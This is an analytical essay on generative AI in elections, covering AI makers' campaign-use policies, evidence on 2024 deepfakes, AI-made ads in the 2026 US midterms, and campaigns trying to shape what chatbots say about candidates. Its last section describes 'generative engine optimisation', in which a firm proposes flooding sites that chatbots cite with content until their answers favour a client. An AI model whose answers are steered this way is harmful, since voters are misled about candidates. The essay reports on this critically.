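Many consultants may be using AI in ways its makers forbid. In the AAPC survey, 74% of consultants used ChatGPT. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use of its products for political campaigning, while its statement on the midterms prohibits only "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The statement suggests that OpenAI accepts other campaign uses. A consultant who has ChatGPT summarise a debate probably complies with the statement but may break the formal policy. Neither text makes clear whether forty emails to 5,000 voters would count as "scaled".

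OpenAI has not always enforced its ban. In an earlier test, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to generate personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy at the time explicitly prohibited campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. One successful attempt doesn't show how often OpenAI stops such requests today. The company has since refused political advertising in its own products for the 2026 midterms. Six days before the vote, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that it had also set up a team to watch for misuse and unintended model behaviour.

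Other companies' policies vary. Anthropic's prohibitions are similar to OpenAI's, according to Bernard, and it tests how its models respond to both legitimate and illegitimate election requests, including requests to run a campaign autonomously. Google's election statement mainly covers search, advertising and YouTube, and does not mention safeguards against using Gemini to make deceptive content. Perplexity prohibits campaign use. xAI, the developer of Grok, has no clear election policy.

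Rules can also change too late for a particular election. Nine days after the midterms, *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had clarified that its advertising policy bars advertisers from using AI to impersonate public figures, even if they disclose it.

Because a campaign can switch models when one refuses, these rules may mainly disadvantage scrupulous candidates. If a council candidate follows OpenAI's formal policy and writes her own leaflets while her opponent ignores it, the rule gives him an advantage without reducing the amount of AI in the race.

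### What people expected of 2024

Many people expected generative AI to disrupt the 2024 elections, which were held in more than 60 countries. At a Harvard event in 2023, Nancy Gibbs, who directs the Shorenstein Center on media and politics, predicted that history would remember 2024 as the first AI election (*AI and Democracy*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences (*The AI Election Panic*, Tech Policy Press). A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or imagery that shows someone saying or doing something they never did.

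The computer scientist Hany Farid made a more careful forecast in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024). He wrote that AI-generated misinformation would definitely affect the election, but that nobody knew how much. Low counts of deepfakes can refute Jourová's prediction but not Farid's, because a single changed vote would make his true.

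Several notable AI fakes appeared. Robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire reached up to 20,000 voters and discouraged them from voting, and Donald Trump shared an AI-made image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But AI content made up a small part of the misinformation that researchers and fact-checkers found. The table shows figures from other studies and organisations, collected in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025).

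| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified during elections | Under 1% |
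| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they meaningfully affected the results.

### The case against alarm

Simon and Altay argue that AI misinformation can change an election only if somebody makes it, voters see it and it persuades them. AI makes the first step much easier, but it was already easy, since people can take a photograph out of context, slow down a video or simply lie. Doubling the supply of misinformation will not necessarily double its audience, because voters' attention is limited, most people get political news from a few sources they already trust, and those who read a lot of misinformation usually go looking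 for it.

The best evidence for this argument about marginal uplift comes from an analysis of uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED. Simon and Altay report that the analysis found half of the uses were not deceptive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. Anyone with image-editing software could have made a picture of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. AI more plausibly provided uplift for the Biden calls, because faking his voice without it would have required a good impressionist.

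The low counts offer limited reassurance because they measure the share of fact-checked items, not the share of what voters saw. One deepfake with five million views may matter more than a thousand false posts with fifty views each. Fact-checkers can also recognise a cloned voice much more easily than a paragraph drafted by ChatGPT, so the counts probably capture mainly images, audio and video. They provide very little evidence about language models, which are more likely to have written emails and leaflets that nobody checked.

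It is hard to tell whether a fake recording changed the result of Slovakia's 2023 election. The recording, in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud, went viral two days before the vote, and he lost to a pro-Russian candidate. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, but Simon and Altay point to deep social divisions, distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia. Those conditions could explain the defeat without the recording, but they could also have made voters more willing to believe it, so they don't rule out an effect.

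Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed voters on a massive scale, it would have left traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. That is a good argument against an effect of 10 points, but not against one of 1 point. Polls in the 2026 Senate races were typically off by 6.4 points on the winning margin, which would easily hide a small effect of AI. Simon and Altay accept much of this, concluding that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones, and they call for much better data.

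Critics of this view mostly argue that one quiet year is weak evidence about the next. Just Security's *Don’t Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned against a false sense of security when 2024 was only half over. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared, but caution against mistaking that success for stability. These warnings are reasonable, since models have improved a great deal since 2024 and far more consultants now use them every day.

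The persuasion experiments described earlier give more reason for concern. David Rand, who worked on them, told Marketplace that conversations with a chatbot built to persuade had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. Simon replied to such findings in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, arguing that deeply held political views are still hard to change and that AI's impact on elections will probably stay limited.

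The experiments and the 2024 counts can both be right, because the experiments measured what happens when people spend several minutes with a persuasive model, and few voters did that in 2024. Better models don't give voters more time for politics, so the strongest part of Simon and Altay's argument still mostly holds. Their evidence on how campaigns use AI is more dated and isn't a reliable description of 2026.

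### The 2026 midterms and elections elsewhere

AI was much more visible in American political advertising in 2026. By September 4, two months before the midterms, researchers had identified at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and sponsors had spent just under $80 million showing them (Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026)). In May, researchers had found 33, with spending of about $20 million. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the 164, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%.

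These figures are minimums. The researchers found advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in their own tracking, so they will have missed many in which AI only wrote the script or cleaned up the sound. Of the advertisements they found, 69% had no disclaimer, and the true share is probably higher because advertisements that disclose their use of AI are easier to find.

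The $80 million mostly paid for airtime, which the sponsors would have needed for any advertisement, so it doesn't measure what AI contributed. If AI reduced the cost of making each advertisement from $15,000, the figure Hewitt and colleagues assumed, to $1,500, the sponsors would have saved about $2.2 million on 164 advertisements, or less than 3% of the $80 million. The uplift would be larger if AI also made the advertisements more persuasive, but counting the advertisements can't show whether it did.

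Using AI can also lose a campaign votes. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, removed an AI tool from his campaign website after people used it to make images in which he seemed to ask for Hitler's endorsement, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025). His opponents also attacked him for admitting that he asked AI tools for a second opinion on policy. An estimate of uplift has to subtract any votes lost this way, though a council candidate who uses AI to write a leaflet is unlikely to attract as much attention.

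The experiments that Lin and colleagues ran around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland don't show that AI affected either result, though their timing makes them easy to mistake for evidence that it did.

Better evidence on the midterms should arrive in 2027, when researchers can match campaigns' contact lists to updated public records of who voted. Some uses of AI may take longer to become known. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) gives the example of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning and seemed far behind on advertising. It was actually relying heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data from the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Learning that a campaign secretly used a tool doesn't show that the tool worked, and Simon and Altay call the effects of Cambridge Analytica's targeting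 "supposed".

Much of what the public hears about AI in the midterms will come from people who sell it. A company might announce that 35 of its 50 clients won, but incumbents and candidates in safe districts usually win. If forecasts from before the company started work gave its clients an average 72% chance of winning, the expected number of wins without its help would be 36. A candidate considering the product should ask for a full list of clients, including those who lost, and compare their results with what forecasters expected.

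### Influencing what chatbots say about candidates

A campaign can also gain from AI that voters use. Some voters now ask ChatGPT or Claude about the candidates, as they would a search engine, and campaigns have begun trying to shape the answers. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a proposal that a Texas firm, Visigent, wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed to create hundreds of policy pages in a form that chatbots can easily use, place content on websites they often cite, including Reddit, and keep changing the content until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. The report does not establish that his campaign accepted the proposal.

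Consultants call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which tries to get a website to the top of search results. Fees range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring what chatbots say to tens of thousands for a service that includes consulting and buying media.

Campaigns can also influence chatbots' answers for free. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that supports new candidates, told Marketplace about a man running for the board of Denver's regional transit district. When people asked chatbots about the race, the answers often suggested that the office did not exist. The candidate posted a profile on Ballotpedia, a free election website, and arranged profiles for his opponents so that the site would list the race. In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Haines also said that chatbots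 often draw on ordinary search results, so a campaign has to appear there first. He added that it helps to answer common questions and give fuller policy positions on the campaign's own website.

Correcting errors may be the best reason to do this work. During one Scottish election, a chatbot named a candidate who didn't exist, and AI gave the wrong district for a voter's address. A voter who hears that a race isn't real, or that somebody else is standing, may never look up the actual candidates. Such mistakes are probably most common in small races, where chatbots have little reliable text to draw on. But for a presidential candidate, a few hundred new pages are a tiny addition to what others have already written.

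Estimates of how much voters use chatbots for election information seem to conflict. Cameron Hickey, who runs the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters that about 25% of eligible American voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. In Britain, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But elections or voting came up in only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

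The American figures are compatible because one counts people and the other counts conversations. If each conversation has a 0.51% chance of touching on elections, someone who has 56 conversations during a campaign has a 25% chance of at least one that does (1 − 0.9949⁵⁶). Most voters who ask about elections may do so only once or twice.

A council candidate has few votes to gain from chatbot answers, but trying for them can take little work. Suppose that 6,000 people vote, 2% of them ask a chatbot about the race, and accurate information about her wins over one in 20 of those who ask, which gains her six votes. A Ballotpedia profile and a clear page of policies might take her an afternoon and win most of the six. The uplift from a monitoring service is only the votes it adds to those. If she paid $300 a month for three months and gained one more vote, that vote would have cost her $900.

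Vendors can measure whether a chatbot's answers change, and the Reuters report indicates that some strategists' fees depend on how often chatbots mention their client. Neither measure shows an effect on votes. Haines, whose organisation built its own tool to track such answers, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over them. A campaign could test this claim by listing twenty local issues, publishing pages on ten chosen at random, and asking several chatbots about all twenty every day for a month. If answers improved only on the ten issues with pages, the pages probably caused the improvement.

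A campaign that influences chatbots' answers may lose that influence before election day, because opponents can publish pages too and AI companies often change their models and search methods. Companies also differ in how they handle political questions. Haines finds chatbots surprisingly willing to rank candidates and recommend one, while Anthropic says it trains its models to give different political viewpoints equal depth. A candidate might pay to become a chatbot's recommendation in September, but by October the chatbot might only list everyone on the ballot.
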